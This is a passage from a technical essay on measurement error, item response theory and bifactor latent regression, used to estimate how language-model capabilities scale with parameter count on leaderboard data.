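| Add the same number to all | Steeper, mostly because of the smallest models | From 0.20 to 0.48 as the added number went from −40 million to +40 million |
| Stretch all log sizes away from their average by a factor $s$ | Divided by $s$ | Divided by $s$ |
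| Multiply each by a random factor | Shrinks by $k$ | Slow decline and much more uncertainty |

The added number had such a large effect because the smallest Chinchilla model has only 42 million parameters. Adding the same number to the size of a model with several billion parameters would barely change its log size.

### When the parameter count is the wrong measure

A parameter count can be accurate and still be the wrong measure of size for the question. A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only a few of its sub-networks, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total count. The Hugging Face forum thread *How can I tell the size of a model before downloading it?* gives the example of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, named for its 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. The two counts differ by a factor of 23, or 1.4 on a base-10 log scale. With a slope of 1,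 the choice between them changes the model's predicted capability by 1.4 units.

A mixture-of-experts model has two correct parameter counts: the total, which determines how much memory it needs, and the active count, which largely determines how much computation it uses per word. Hardy and colleagues include a separate indicator for these models, which can account for the average difference between the two counts but not for how that difference varies from model to model. On the general factor, the indicator's coefficient is −0.84 and the size slope is 1.05. We would expect this if only active parameters mattered and the recorded totals were about six times the active counts, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

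The same problem arises for ordinary models. Researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters, the table that converts words into numbers at the model's input. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song in which including these parameters raised the exponent on size from 0.135 to 0.366. Some merges stack layers from several models, which increases the count without any further training. In an extreme case, someone uploaded a gigantic model whose parameters were all zero, so its parameter count was correct but had nothing to do with capability. Aleem complained in *Irresponsible* that the upload abused a ranking of models by size.

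For forecasting, the most important mismatch is between parameters and training, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimated separate slopes for parameters and for training tokens (words or parts of words). I converted the slopes to tenfold increases and give them in standard deviations of skill between model families, after allowing for size and tokens. For mathematical skill, they are 1.0 for parameters and 1.8 for tokens. For common-sense reasoning, they are 1.9 for parameters and 0.9 for tokens.

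If a regression leaves out tokens, its slope on size includes part of their effect. The slope becomes $b_s + b_t\,d$, where $b_s$ and $b_t$ are the slopes for parameters and tokens, and $d$ is the average change in log tokens for a tenfold increase in parameters. The table applies this formula to the estimates, leaving out a small interaction term.

| Training text of a model ten times larger | Size slope, mathematics | Size slope, common sense |
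|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| The same amount | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Half as much | 0.5 | 1.7 |

If training text grows in proportion to model size, both skills seem to depend equally on size, although most of the gain in mathematics comes from the text. If larger models are trained on less text, size seems to matter little for mathematics. The slope therefore depends on how much text the developers of the models in the data use at each model size.

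This also affects forecasts based on computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation to train. A forecaster who applies the slope of 2.8 to a tenfold increase in computation would expect twice the true gain.

None of these is a random error that $k$ can correct. The analyst has to choose the measure that fits the question or include both in the regression. The data may not allow including both, since Cai and colleagues have token counts for only 216 models from the leaderboard's second version, about a twentieth of the number of models Hardy and colleagues use.

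### Remedies for wrong numbers and labels

*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* points out that correcting an error in a predictor requires information beyond the main data. In nutrition that information is hard to get because nobody can observe exactly what people eat. For language models it should be fairly easy to get. An analyst could draw 400 models at random, count their parameters from the original files and check their labels against the documentation. If 5 per cent of the sizes were badly wrong, the sample would contain about 20 such errors. A program could then remove most of the error in size by recounting the parameters of every model whose files are still online. Errors in the labels would be harder to remove, since many developers may not have documented their post-training.

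If we have an estimate of the error variance, the simplest correction is regression calibration. It replaces each recorded size $w$ with the average true size of models that have the same recorded size and label, $kw + (1-k)\mu_D$. In the example, this restores the slope to 1 and the tuning effect to zero, but it widens the margin of error, by about 20 per cent for the size slope even if we know $k$ exactly.

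Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) reaches the same goal by adding error to recorded size in steps, refitting the regression after each step, and extending the trend back to zero error. In the example, doubling the error variance lowers the slope from 0.83 to 0.71, and tripling it gives 0.63. A quadratic curve through these three points gives a slope of 0.98 at zero error, close to the true slope of 1. As *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) notes, SIMEX also needs a known or well-estimated error variance.

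An instrument is a second variable that is related to true size but not to the error in the record, and that affects capability only through size. With such a variable $z$, we can estimate the slope as $\mathrm{Cov}(z, \theta \mid D)/\mathrm{Cov}(z, w \mid D)$. The size in a model's name could be an instrument for the parameter count from its weight files. This fails where the leaderboard took its count from the name, because both then contain the same error. I see no good instrument for post-training. Whether a model uses a chat template is related to tuning, but the template also changes how the model answers.

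Without validation data, an analyst can still try a range of assumptions about the measurement error. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) develops this approach with examples from blood pressure. The table applies it to the regression above, using the values an analyst would observe: a size slope of 0.83, a tuning effect of 0.05, a variance of 0.30 in recorded log size within each label, and a size gap of 0.3.

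| Assumed error variance | Typical error in size | Corrected size slope | Corrected tuning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | factor of 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | factor of 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | factor of 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | factor of 2.1 | 1.25 | −0.08 |

The size slope stays clearly positive in every row, but the tuning effect disappears and then changes sign. A tuning effect this small would not be credible without a check of the recorded sizes. A tuning effect of 0.5 would stay positive in every row.

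Latent regression as Hardy and colleagues use it corrects none of these errors, because it models the noise in the answers but treats log size and the labels as exact. Even if we knew every model's capability perfectly, the slope in the example would still be 0.83 and tuning would still seem to add 0.05. One could add an equation that relates recorded size to true size and estimate everything together, using the likelihood or Bayesian methods that Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues describe in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*. But *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports little work on extending the common corrections to errors in both the outcome and the predictors. The extra equation would also need an error variance, which the leaderboard does not supply.

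## From answers on test items to latent capabilities

Latent regression needs a rule that connects a language model's hidden capability with its right and wrong answers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, provides one. It uses all the answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. In 1968, Allan Birnbaum set out the version used here. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies item response theory to language models, one benchmark and one capability at a time. The research institute Ai2 has since extended that work to several capabilities at once in a method called BenchMIRT.

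### One item and one capability

The two-parameter logistic model describes each item with two numbers. If language model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$, its probability of getting item $j$ right is

$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The loading $a_j$ determines how steeply the probability of success rises with capability, and $b_j$ determines how hard the item is. The probability is 50 per cent when $\theta_i = b_j/a_j$, which equals 1 for both items below.

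| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Chance at $\theta=0$ | Chance at $\theta=1$ | Chance at $\theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1.5 | 1.5 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |

Suppose two language models each get one of these two items right, so both have an observed score of 50 per cent. The first gets the steep item right and the flat one wrong. The probability of that pattern is 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.31 at a capability of 2 and 0.18 × 0.62 = 0.11 at a capability of 0, so it is almost three times as likely at the higher capability. The second language model gives the opposite answers, which are almost three times as likely at the lower capability. The capability estimate therefore depends on which items a language model gets right, and steep items count for more.

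The loadings and difficulties come from the same data. An item gets a high loading if language models that do well on the other items get it right much more often than those that do badly.

This formula doesn't account for guessing. Its curve falls to zero for very weak language models, but they will still answer about a quarter of four-choice questions correctly. Hardy and colleagues use the two-parameter version for all six benchmarks, including GPQA, where the average score is only 30 per cent. Lucky answers make the fitted curve too flat, so the loadings on items where this happens will tend to be too low. A three-parameter version adds a floor to the curve, but the floor is hard to estimate.

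### A general factor and six specific factors

The bifactor model, which Hardy and colleagues chose for their regression, gives each item two capabilities to depend on:

$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{j0}\,\theta_{i0} + a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} - b_j)}}$$

The general factor $\theta_{i0}$ appears in the equation for every item. The benchmark-specific factor $\theta_{ik}$ appears only for the items of benchmark $k$.

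For example, a mathematics item might have a general loading of 1, a specific loading of 1.5 and a difficulty of 2. Language model A has a general factor of 2 and a mathematics factor of 0, while language model B has a general factor of 0.5 and a mathematics factor of 1. Both have a 50 per cent chance of solving the item, so the mathematics result alone doesn't distinguish them. If both have average science factors, A has a 73 per cent chance of solving a science item with a general loading of 1 and a difficulty of 1, and B has a 38 per cent chance. Answers on other benchmarks therefore show how much of a mathematics result is due to the general factor.

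A language model's answers to individual test items can determine its latent capabilities, because items in the same benchmark differ in how much they depend on each factor. Hardy and colleagues point out that two models can have the same score on every benchmark and still differ in their capabilities, since six benchmark totals cannot determine seven unknowns.

The mathematics factor is what the mathematics items still share after the general factor is accounted for, so it is not the same as mathematical ability. If a change in training raised the general factor by 1 and lowered the mathematics factor by 0.2, the chance of solving the item above would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Scores on a benchmark can therefore improve even when the slope on its specific factor is negative.

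### Fixing the scale, the sign and the correlations

The answers alone do not determine all the numbers in the bifactor equation. If we double every capability and halve every loading, all the probabilities stay the same. Analysts therefore fix the scale, usually by giving each factor a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation among the language models.

A factor's sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the factor and all its loadings leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the solution is unique except for such reversals and the order of the factors. The benchmark labels determine the order, and choosing positive loadings ensures that a higher factor value means more capability.

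The last convention concerns correlations between factors. *A note on identifiability conditions in confirmatory factor analysis* (2019) considers the case in which all the items of one factor also belong to a second, wider factor. It proves that, without further restrictions, the data then cannot determine the narrower factor itself or the loadings on the wider one. A bifactor model has this problem with every specific factor, since all its items also load on the general factor. For any number $c$,

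$$a_{j0}\,\theta_{i0} + a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} = (a_{j0} - c\,a_{jk})\,\theta_{i0} + a_{jk}\,(\theta_{ik} + c\,\theta_{i0})$$

So we could move part of the general factor into the mathematics factor, lower the general loadings to match, and predict exactly the same answers. The new mathematics factor would be correlated with the general one, so requiring all the factors to be uncorrelated, or orthogonal, rules this out. With seven factors, that means setting 21 correlations to zero. These zeros are a choice about how to divide the capabilities, and the data can't show that this division is the natural one.

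The regression function that Hardy and colleagues print assigns the general factor to items 1 to $n$, where $n$ is the number of items per benchmark. Read literally, that covers only the first benchmark. Their equations and their other listing put the general factor on every item, so this is probably a slip in the printed version, and anyone who reuses the published code should check it.

### Factor analysis and principal components

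Fitting a bifactor model is a kind of factor analysis, which is easy to confuse with principal component analysis. Factor analysis splits each indicator, such as a benchmark score, into a part due to the factor and an error of its own:

$$x_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

Principal component analysis has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the indicators that has the largest variance, including variance from noise.

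Suppose three standardised scores depend on one capability with loadings of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40. The correlations between the scores are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32, and factor analysis recovers the three loadings exactly. The first principal component correlates 0.86, 0.86 and 0.63 with the scores, so the noisiest score seems to measure the capability much better than it does. This overstatement shrinks as more scores are added. If every true loading is 0.50, each score correlates 0.61 with the first component when there are six scores and 0.51 when there are a hundred. A principal component analysis of six benchmark totals is therefore more prone to overstating loadings than one of several hundred items.

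Confirmatory factor analysis also tests a hypothesis about which items may depend on which factors. The analyst specifies this structure in advance, works out the correlations it implies, and compares them with the observed ones. For right-or-wrong items, the comparison uses tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two items would correlate if we could see a continuous degree of success behind each answer.

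Earlier studies did not agree on the structure of language models' capabilities. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns notes that the fit was below the usual threshold in social science, which Burnell's team had expected because they had so few language models. Ilić and Gignac had a larger sample from the first version of the leaderboard, but could not find an acceptable way to divide its tasks among separate capabilities.

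### Six structures compared

Hardy and colleagues compared six structures on the second version of the leaderboard. Fitting all 20,743 items at once was not feasible, so they drew a small random set from each benchmark, at least 30 items in total, and fitted all six structures to the sampled items. They repeated this 400 times, using about 3,000 language models each time. The table gives the median results.

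| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Single factor | One general factor and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Second-order | A general factor that acts only through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
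| Bifactor | A general factor and six specific ones, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific factors may correlate with each other | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The first two measures assess fit to the correlations between items. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, and values up to 0.06 traditionally count as close fit. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which no items are related, and values of at least 0.95 conventionally count as good fit. The other two measures assess predictions of answers left out of the fitting. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the actual answer, coded 0 or 1.

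No structure reaches the usual CFI cutoff of 0.95, so the bifactor model is only the best of several imperfect descriptions. Hardy and colleagues argue that the usual cutoffs may not apply to a sample of thousands of language models, because researchers calibrated them on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 indicators.

The held-out predictions are weak evidence for a general factor. Independent factors predict almost as well as the bifactor model, 0.90 against 0.91, because a language model's other mathematics answers already give a lot of information about its next one. The bifactor model's advantage is small but fairly consistent across samples. The correlations between benchmarks are much stronger evidence. Independent factors imply that these correlations are zero, and their CFI is only 0.31. A single general factor raises it to 0.70.

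The correlated bifactor model fits the correlations best, and it beat the plain bifactor model in a significance test in every repetition. Hardy and colleagues still prefer the plain model for its balance of fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. They treat the correlated model as a check on how much a more flexible model could achieve, though they concede that it "may be the best representation".

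The poor AUC of the structure with correlated factors is a weak reason to reject it. This structure adds only 15 correlations to the one with independent factors, and estimating 15 more parameters from thousands of language models should not cause enough overfitting to reduce the AUC from 0.90 to 0.55. Its median error was also as low as that of the other structures. The low AUC looks more like the result of a fault in how the program calculated the held-out scores for the correlated structures, at least in some of the samples.

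The check with shuffled items provides a better argument. In each sample, Hardy and colleagues also randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same, and refitted the structures. If a structure fits well because benchmarks group related items, shuffling should make the fit much worse. The CFI values below are averages from a regression over all the samples, so they differ slightly from the medians above. The last column shows how much of each structure's improvement over a single factor remains after shuffling.

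| Structure | CFI, true benchmarks | CFI, shuffled items | Improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single factor | 0.760 | 0.760 | – |
| Second-order | 0.803 | 0.778 | 42% |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 43% |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 45% |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 | 87% |

When the items are shuffled so that its groups are meaningless, the correlated bifactor model keeps nearly nine-tenths of its improvement in fit. It still fits better than the plain bifactor model does with the true benchmarks. Its good fit is therefore poor evidence about how the benchmarks are related.

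The bi-factor model's general and specific factors can also be hard to separate. If the specific factors are allowed to correlate, a correlation between two benchmarks could come from the general factor or from a correlation between their specific factors. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* gives conditions under which the two can still be distinguished. One is that, in a benchmark with three or more items, no two items have the same ratio of general to specific loading. With only a few noisy items per benchmark, many of these ratios will be close.

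The check counts somewhat against the plain bifactor too, since 45 per cent of its improvement remains. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain which items go together once the general factor is removed.

### How reliable the factors are

Even if the structure is right, each factor may be hard to measure. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities on held-out data for the bifactor model and for independent factors.

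| Factor | Reliability, bifactor | Reliability, independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.85 | – |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| BBH | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The four low values have two explanations. MMLU-Pro and BBH measure something fairly well when they have a factor to themselves, but most of it is the general factor, so little remains that is specific to them. GPQA and MuSR were already noisy before the general factor was separated out.

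When a factor's reliability is 0.29, the noise in its estimates has about two and a half times the variance of the real differences between language models. Because reliability limits R-squared, a regression of those estimates on size and post-training could explain at most 29 per cent of their variance, compared with 85 per cent for the general factor. A weak result for MuSR would therefore be poor evidence that size doesn't matter for it.

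Many statistical programs report posterior mean scores, which are pulled towards the average in proportion to their uncertainty. Ordinary regression on these scores shrinks the slopes too, which is a reason to estimate the capabilities and the regression together.

Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, ten times as many comparable items would raise a factor's reliability from 0.29 to 0.80. GPQA and MuSR have enough items for this, so the low figures partly reflect the small samples. But the formula assumes that the errors on new items are independent.

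### Local independence

Local independence is the assumption that, once we know a language model's capabilities, its answer to one item tells us nothing more about its answer to another. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) expresses this as an equation in which the probability of getting both items right is the product of the probabilities of getting each one right. A language model with chances of 60 and 50 per cent on two items should therefore get both right 30 per cent of the time. If both items are about the same passage, the figure might be 45 per cent, because a model that understands the passage will tend to get both right and one that misreads it will tend to get both wrong.

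Shared texts, similar wording and the order of questions can cause such dependence, according to *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017). Another cause is a capability or habit missing from the statistical model. If a habit with variance $\sigma^2$ affects items $a$ and $b$ with strengths $h_a$ and $h_b$, it adds $h_a h_b \sigma^2$ to their covariance. The benchmark-specific factors allow for dependence among items of the same benchmark.

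To find dependence between items that the factors don't explain, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much correlation remained between each pair of items after fitting and averaged the results over many samples. Some dependence remained under all six structures. The structures generally underestimated the correlation between items from different benchmarks, but they overestimated it between MuSR and IFEval. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training practices may push scores on these two benchmarks in opposite directions.

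*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports more reassuring results. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions, the average correlation remaining between items was 0.004, and only 1 per cent of item pairs exceeded 0.20. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0.2 per cent of pairs did. The two findings are compatible because this study examined each benchmark separately, while the most consistent misfit on the leaderboard was between benchmarks. An average near zero is also expected, since the fitted capability accounts for whatever all the items share.

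If a few pairs of items have dependent errors, assuming independence makes a benchmark seem more precise than it is, and the problem grows with the length of the test. If the errors of $m$ items have an average correlation of $r$, the error variance of their mean is about $1 + (m-1)r$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. Suppose 1 per cent of pairs correlate at 0.20 and the rest not at all, so that $r$ is 0.002. The true standard error is then about 9 per cent larger than one that assumes independence for a test of 100 items, and 73 per cent larger for a test of 1,000.

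Dependence can also change what a factor means. A habit that affects one benchmark, like the format habits discussed earlier, can be mistaken for that benchmark's specific factor. If the habit affects several benchmarks, the bifactor model can only represent it through the general factor, so language models that handle the answer format well everywhere would seem more capable in general.

Related language models can make test items with unrelated content seem connected. For example, this will happen to two items if fifty fine-tunes of one base model all inherit the same memorised answers to them. The contributor term in the regression accounts for some of this effect. The comparison of the six structures has no such term and treats the language models as independent, so its significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

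The source of the dependence is hard to trace. The review *Item Response Theory* (2021) warns that a poor fit for a particular pair of items does not prove that the pair itself is the cause. Hardy and colleagues likewise say that their own test can show that a constraint is wrong but not why.

### Do bifactor models fit too easily?

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits, have a more basic objection to the bifactor model, which is that it fits almost anything. In *On the complexity of item response theory models*, Bonifay and Cai (2017) fitted several kinds of model to 1,000 sets of random answers. The bifactor model tended strongly to fit whatever it was given. A one-factor model with a guessing floor did not, although it had 21 free parameters and the bifactor model only 20 (*Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models*, slides, 2016). Common criteria such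 as AIC and BIC penalise a model for its number of parameters, so they would miss flexibility that comes from the form of its equations. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this point about factor models more widely in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*.

On the leaderboard data, the bifactor model also has more parameters. With 30 items, it has 60 loadings, while the second-order structure has 36. The second-order structure is a restricted bifactor model. It defines each benchmark factor as $\gamma_k$ times the general factor plus a remainder, so every item of that benchmark must depend on the general factor and the remainder in the same ratio. The bifactor model lets each item have its own ratio, so it can always fit the data at least as well.

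Comparing the two models by fit can be misleading. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* describes simulations in which Morgan and others generated test scores from a second-order structure. With 800 simulated test-takers, the bifactor model still scored better on fit measures 66 to 83 per cent of the time. When the bifactor model was true, it scored better every time. A better fit for the bifactor model is therefore only 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely when that model is true as when the second-order structure is, which makes it very weak evidence.

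That paper found that the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons on tests of human mental abilities, and it argues that many large data sets together give more decisive evidence than one. This argument applies less here because the 400 samples contain different items from the same six benchmarks, answered by the same language models, so a bias towards the bifactor model could recur in all of them.

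The general factor may be inflated too. Ximénez, Revuelta and Castañeda (2022) observe in *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* that researchers commonly assume no item depends on another group's specific factor. But an MMLU-Pro question that requires algebra may well depend on the same skill as the MATH items. If the model leaves out that link, the general factor has to account for the resulting correlation. The correlations may not even come from a general factor. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers whether abilities influence one another directly in a network, which could also make the bifactor model look best.

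Hardy and colleagues accept that bifactor models exaggerate general factors in human data, and say that nobody has studied whether they do the same for language models. Their best defence is the shuffling check, in which the bifactor model lost 55 per cent of its improvement over a single factor, a loss that flexibility alone can't explain. The general factor also depends little on the bifactor form. A single factor already accounts for most of the improvement in CFI over independent factors, and the general factor's reliability stays between 0.82 and 0.89 in all four structures that include it.

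There is therefore good evidence for a strong common dimension, although part of that dimension may reflect answer format, shared training data or model size. The evidence for the specific factors is much weaker, because their meaning depends on which loadings the analyst sets to zero, and four of the six have reliabilities below 0.30.

A simulation could test the objection. An analyst would generate artificial answers from the second-order model, using loadings estimated from the leaderboard, and fit both models to them. If the bifactor model fit better by as much on the artificial answers as on the real ones, its better fit on the leaderboard would be no reason to prefer it.

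## Estimating capabilities and their regression together

The simplest way to relate capability to size is to estimate each language model's score on a factor, then regress those scores on log size as if they were exact. The first factor analyses of language models did this. Latent regression does both steps at once, which matters most for factors that are hard to measure.

### Early two-step studies

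Burnell, Hao and two colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. As described earlier, they found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These were related differently to model size and to instruction tuning. With only 29 models, such comparisons are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.50 between a factor and size, for example, would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.73.

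In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models from the first version of the leaderboard and found a general factor that rose with parameter count, with diminishing returns. Size explained about 25 per cent of the factor's variance. A straight line in log size also predicts diminishing returns to each added parameter, so the finding is compatible with the regressions used here.

Model size explained 25 per cent of the variance in the general factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50. If the scores had a reliability of 0.85, the true share would be about 29 per cent. Kearns argues that capabilities estimated without size turn into proxies for the parameter count. Size clearly mattered in that sample, but the general factor was far from being just a proxy for it. The share would probably have been higher in a sample with a wider range of sizes.

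### Why posterior mean scores shrink the slope

A posterior mean score is a compromise between a language model's own answers and the average of all the language models. Let $y_i = \theta_i + e_i$ be the estimate from the answers alone, with reliability $\rho$. If the average capability is zero, the score is

$$\tilde\theta_i = \rho\, y_i = \rho\,(\theta_i + e_i)$$

If capability rises by $\beta$ for a tenfold increase in size and the error is unrelated to size, the scores rise by only $\rho\beta$. A true slope of 0.52 becomes 0.44 at a reliability of 0.85, and 0.15 at 0.29. This happens because the formula pulls large and small models towards the same average, which removes part of the real difference between them.

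This is consistent with the earlier result that noise in a benchmark score leaves its raw slope unchanged. The error $e_i$ still averages out, but the slope shrinks because the software multiplies each estimate by $\rho$.

Unshrunk scores avoid the problem. The usual choice is the maximum likelihood score, the capability that makes a language model's answers most probable. But this score is infinite if the answers are all right or all wrong, which happens often on short tests. For example, a language model with a 12 per cent chance of answering each of five mathematics items correctly gets all five wrong 53 per cent of the time. Dropping such models would bias the regression, because they are mostly the weak ones. A variant called weighted likelihood gives them finite scores.

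We can also undo the shrinkage by dividing each score by its reliability. If the capability has a variance of 1 and $s_i$ is the software's posterior standard deviation for language model $i$, the reliability is $\rho_i = 1 - s_i^2$. The division recovers $y_i$, whose error variance is $s_i^2/(1-s_i^2)$. For example, a score of 0.30 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.84 becomes about 1.0, with an error variance of 2.4. The second regression can then allow for the different error variances.

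Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019) develop three corrected two-step methods of this kind in *Correction for Item Response Theory Latent Trait Measurement Error in Linear Mixed Effects Models*. They point out that using a single reliability for everyone is too crude, because a fixed test usually measures people in the middle of the range more precisely than those at the ends.

They also defend the two-step approach, arguing that estimating everything together is not always better. A mistake in one part of a joint model can distort the others, and the regression can change what a factor means. On the leaderboard, for instance, the joint fit could raise the loadings of items closely related to size, making the "general" factor partly a size factor. Estimating the factor first makes such a change easier to notice. Hardy and colleagues therefore fit the bifactor model with and without the regression to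 check that the explanatory variables don't distort it.

### The one-step model

Latent regression puts the equation for capability inside the item model. For capability $k$ of language model $i$, the equation is

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_k + \beta_k x_i + \boldsymbol\gamma_k^\top \mathbf{D}_i + u_{c(i),k} + e_{ik}$$

Here $x_i$ is log size, and $\mathbf{D}_i$ contains the indicators for post-training and for mixture-of-experts models. The contributor effect $u_{c(i),k}$ is the same for all language models from contributor $c(i)$, and the residual $e_{ik}$ is specific to one language model. Hardy and colleagues use one such equation for each of the seven capabilities. The bifactor item model turns these capabilities into a probability of success on each item.

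We never observe the capabilities, so the method averages over all the values they could have. The result is the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the observed answers given the coefficients:

$$L = \prod_c \int \left[\,\prod_{i \in c} \int \prod_j \Pr(y_{ij} \mid \boldsymbol\theta)\; \phi(\boldsymbol\theta;\, \boldsymbol\mu_i + \mathbf{u},\, \Sigma_e)\, d\boldsymbol\theta \right] \phi(\mathbf{u};\, \mathbf{0},\, \Sigma_u)\, d\mathbf{u}$$

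The inner integral averages the probability of one language model's answers over its possible capabilities $\boldsymbol\theta$, weighted by their normal density $\phi$. This density is centred on $\boldsymbol\mu_i + \mathbf{u}$, where $\boldsymbol\mu_i$ is the prediction from size and post-training and $\mathbf{u}$ is the contributor effect. The outer integral averages over the possible values of $\mathbf{u}$ in the same way. The best estimates of the loadings, difficulties and slopes are the values that maximize $L$.

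To see how the answers determine the slope, suppose a language model with $x = 1$ gets an item right and one with $x = -1$ gets it wrong. The item has a loading of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the residual variance is 1. If the slope is 0, each of these answers has a probability of 0.50, so the likelihood is 0.25. If the slope is 1, each has a probability of about 0.70 and the likelihood is 0.49, so the higher slope fits the answers better. The calculation doesn't use a score for either language model, so no score can shrink the slope.

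### Plausible values

Robert Mislevy and others developed the method in the 1980s for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large survey in which each pupil answers only a small part of the questions. Individual scores are therefore very noisy, but the survey has to produce accurate results for groups. In 1997, Adams, Wilson and Wu presented the item model and the regression together as a single multilevel model, with answers nested within pupils.

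Survey organisations also publish plausible values so that other researchers can run their own regressions without refitting the item model. Plausible values are random draws from the range of capabilities that fit a pupil's answers and background. The researcher runs the regression on, say, five sets of draws and averages the five slopes. The squared standard error of the average slope is the average squared standard error within a set plus $(1 + 1/M)$ times the variance of the slopes between sets, where $M$ is the number of sets. This is the formula for multiple imputation, a standard way of handling missing data. American Institutes for Research's *Weighted Marginal Maximum Likelihood Regression Estimation* describes software that can either fit the regression directly or draw plausible values for later use.

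The table compares ways of scoring language models, assuming a capability variance of 1, a slope of 0.52, a standard deviation of 0.5 in log size and a reliability of 0.29.

| What the analyst relates to size | Slope | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| The capability itself | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Estimate from the answers alone | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Posterior mean score, size left out of the model | 0.15 | 0.14 |
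| Posterior mean score, size included in the model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Plausible values, size included in the model | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Including size gives the correct slope because it pulls the scores towards the regression line instead of the overall average. But this also brings the scores of language models of the same size closer together, so size seems to explain more of the variation than it does. Plausible values restore the missing spread, but they must come from a model that includes size, or their slope also shrinks to 0.15.

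The table also matters for a comparison by Hardy and colleagues, who plot general-factor scores against size, first from the bifactor model alone and then from the latent regression. The relationship is weaker in the first plot, and they conclude that "failing to control for ecosystem noise attenuates the apparent effect of scale". But scores from the latent regression would follow size more closely even if size were the only predictor added. Averaging scores over many samples of items, as they do, removes noise from the scores, but they are still pulled towards the regression line.

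For the general factor, this effect should be modest. If the true correlation with size is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.85, the averaged scores from a latent regression would have a correlation with size of about 0.58. For a factor with a reliability of 0.29, as in the table, the correlation would rise from 0.26 to about 0.70. The plots are therefore weak evidence about the benefit of controlling for contributors. The coefficients from the latent regression don't have this problem, since the software estimates them without using the scores.

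An intermediate approach is to save more than a score from the first step. The function described in RDocumentation's *tam.latreg* needs only the likelihood of each person's answers at a grid of possible abilities. If these likelihoods were saved for each model on the leaderboard, an analyst could add a new variable, such as the amount of training text, without refitting the items. This works well for one capability, but a grid for seven would be very large.

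### The fitting algorithm

The marginal likelihood is hard to calculate. Even with only ten grid points for each of seven capabilities, the inner integral needs ten million points per language model. A bifactor model reduces this to about 600, because its specific factors are independent of each other once we fix the general factor. The documentation of mirt, the software that Hardy and colleagues use, recommends a special function that exploits this independence. But many language models share a contributor effect, and mirt offers a different algorithm for statistical models with such shared effects.

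That algorithm is Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro (MH-RM), which Li Cai published in 2010. It replaces the integrals with random draws:

1. Start with rough values for the loadings, difficulties and regression coefficients.
2. For each language model, propose a small random change to its current capabilities. Accept the change if the new values are more probable given the answers and the regression. If they are less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a change to values half as probable succeeds half the time.
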